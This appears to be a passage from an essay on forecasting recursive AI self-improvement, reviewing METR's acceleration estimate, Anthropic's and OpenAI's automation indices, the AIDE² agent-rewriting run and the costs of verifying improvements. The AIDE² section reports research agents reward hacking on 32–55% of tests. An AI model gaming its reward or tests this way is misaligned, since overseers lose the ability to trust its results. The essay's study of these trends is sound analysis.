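METR's assessment provides some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes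 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, since other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Still, limited computing power has probably not prevented a substantial speed-up so far. This doesn't show that r is above one, because the model assumes a fixed number of chips, while Anthropic's computing power was growing.

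Other bottlenecks seem to matter. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but its models are improving only about twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint. However, according to a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, code output could never more than double if non-coding work took half of the engineers' time and strictly limited the rest. So an eightfold rise suggests that the limit isn't strict, or that much of the extra code is less valuable.

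METR's finding also shows that AI can speed up research without a closed loop. According to a summary by Globaia, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. A forecaster who waits for loops to close before expecting faster progress may expect it too late.

### What do the current indicators measure?

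| Indicator | What it measures | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research and development in which Claude does most of the work | 26% in August 2026 | Quality and speed |
| OpenAI's self-improvement index | Performance on an unpublished set of research tasks | 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost, and performance in everyday research |
| AIDE² | Whether a loop can improve a research agent's code | Seven accepted rewrites in eight days | Whether the new agent is better at making further improvements |
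| METR's assessment | How fast Anthropic's models are improving | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Exactly how much is due to AI |

#### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed several public measures of AI development, including how much of the research AI does itself (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). In about 90% of the work, Claude does at least large chunks under close direction.

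The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each category on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the measured work reached full autonomy, so by this measure the loop doesn't yet close at Anthropic.

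The share was below 1% in February, so the trend is striking. A constant bias in Claude's ratings would distort the level more than the trend. But the index counts a task only once Claude does most of it, so if many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it.

The 26% also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

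In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is a reasonable starting point, but the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

#### OpenAI's index

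OpenAI introduced its index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index's tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up code for graphics chips, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model.

Because both scores come from the same kind of test, the 16-point rise is fairly good evidence that the newer model is more useful for AI research. But OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

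OpenAI also says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, so OpenAI is claiming that it can do these tasks, not that the loop closes.

### What did the eight-day AIDE² run show?

AIDE² rewrites the code around a language model, such as its search rules, prompts and memory, but doesn't change the model itself. Every version of the agent had the same dollar budget for each task, so a better score meant more progress for the same money.

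Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always refined its best solution and reread its whole history at each step. The final agent switched between five broad strategies and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent could sometimes make more attempts.

The final agent also cheated less. On a separate set of 38 tests, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a human-engineered agent. The drop amounts to about nine tests and may well be real, but the final agent beat the human-engineered one by only about three tests.

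One accepted rewrite fixed a scoring script that failed every case in a task whenever a single case crashed. The repair was legitimate, but part of the rise in the private score could have come from better scoring instead of better research. The gains on outside benchmarks are therefore more convincing.

The human-engineered agent proposed all 99 rewrites. The loop edited the improved agents, but they took no part in designing their successors.

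Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first 50 steps, had it propose rewrites, and compared it with the human-engineered agent doing the same job. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-engineered one, which may mean it is more efficient. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

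虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. The model improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 points on unseen mathematics problems, while smaller models either didn't benefit or got worse. Despite these gains, a forecaster would still need to know whether the later rounds achieved more than the earlier ones for the same effort.

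### How much of the cost is checking?

In many loops, most of the money goes on checking whether a change helped. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this for agents that learn from a stream of software tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) that an agent uses to improve itself rather than do the tasks. For three elaborate methods, checking candidate improvements accounted for 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tax.

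These are shares of the tokens spent on improvement. The paper's totals imply that checking used about 48%, 54% and 61% of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks themselves. Much of the other spending was also wasted. In one of the three methods, more than half of the tax went to versions that the agent never used again.

A much simpler method matched or beat the three elaborate methods in all four settings, using 66–71% fewer tokens on average. It kept one short note of lessons from failed tasks and added the note to later prompts, without testing whether each revision helped. The accuracy differences were sometimes tiny (in one setting, it led the best rival by one task out of 89), but the token savings were large. A loop can therefore close and improve its agent but still be much less efficient than a simpler method.

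The percentages may not apply to loops that train models, because the agents in this study kept the same weights throughout. Scoring a trained model usually takes little compute compared with training it, which would lower the percentages. But they would rise if training runs were repeated to rule out luck, since each repeat takes as much compute as the original run.

Checking could also take less time. 虎嗅网 describes ELITE, a system that reads the code of several candidate rewrites and combines their best parts without testing each one on real tasks. The final version still had to be tested to see how well it worked. It scored 85.6% on a programming benchmark, while two systems that do test their candidates scored 86.7% and 88.3%. ELITE finished about 8.8 and 3.2 times faster than those systems, respectively.

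### Which observations would change a forecast?

The probabilities in this table are invented, like those in the earlier examples. They are based on a 30% starting chance that the loop's output is competitive, a 30% chance that the loop is cheaper than people, and a 10% chance that r is above one.

| Observation | Claim | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | If false | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
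| The authors report a gain over the starting model on fresh questions | Competitive | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| The authors could easily score the model, but decline when asked | Competitive | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A second team follows the recipe with its own code and gets a similar gain | Competitive | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| The model beats a human team's in a blind test | Competitive | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Full accounts, with failed runs and preparation, show a lower cost for the same result | Cheaper | 40% | 5% | 77% |
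| In 20 runs of each, an improved agent makes further improvements faster than its predecessor | r above one | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| The same test finds no difference | r above one | 15% | 70% | 2% |
| Three generations in a row each take less time for an equal gain, with the number of chips fixed | r above one | 30% | 1% | 77% |

A forecaster can change these numbers, but should choose them before seeing the result, because it is very easy to decide afterwards that a surprising success was to be expected.

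The last row would be hard to observe because companies rarely hold their computing power fixed. A forecaster would have to estimate how much of each gain came from new chips. METR made that kind of estimate for Anthropic, with access that few outsiders have.

A forecaster also can't simply multiply the updates together when the observations overlap. A dozen news stories about METR's assessment count as one observation. A blind win already implies that the loop produced a model, so a separate report that the loop closed adds almost nothing.
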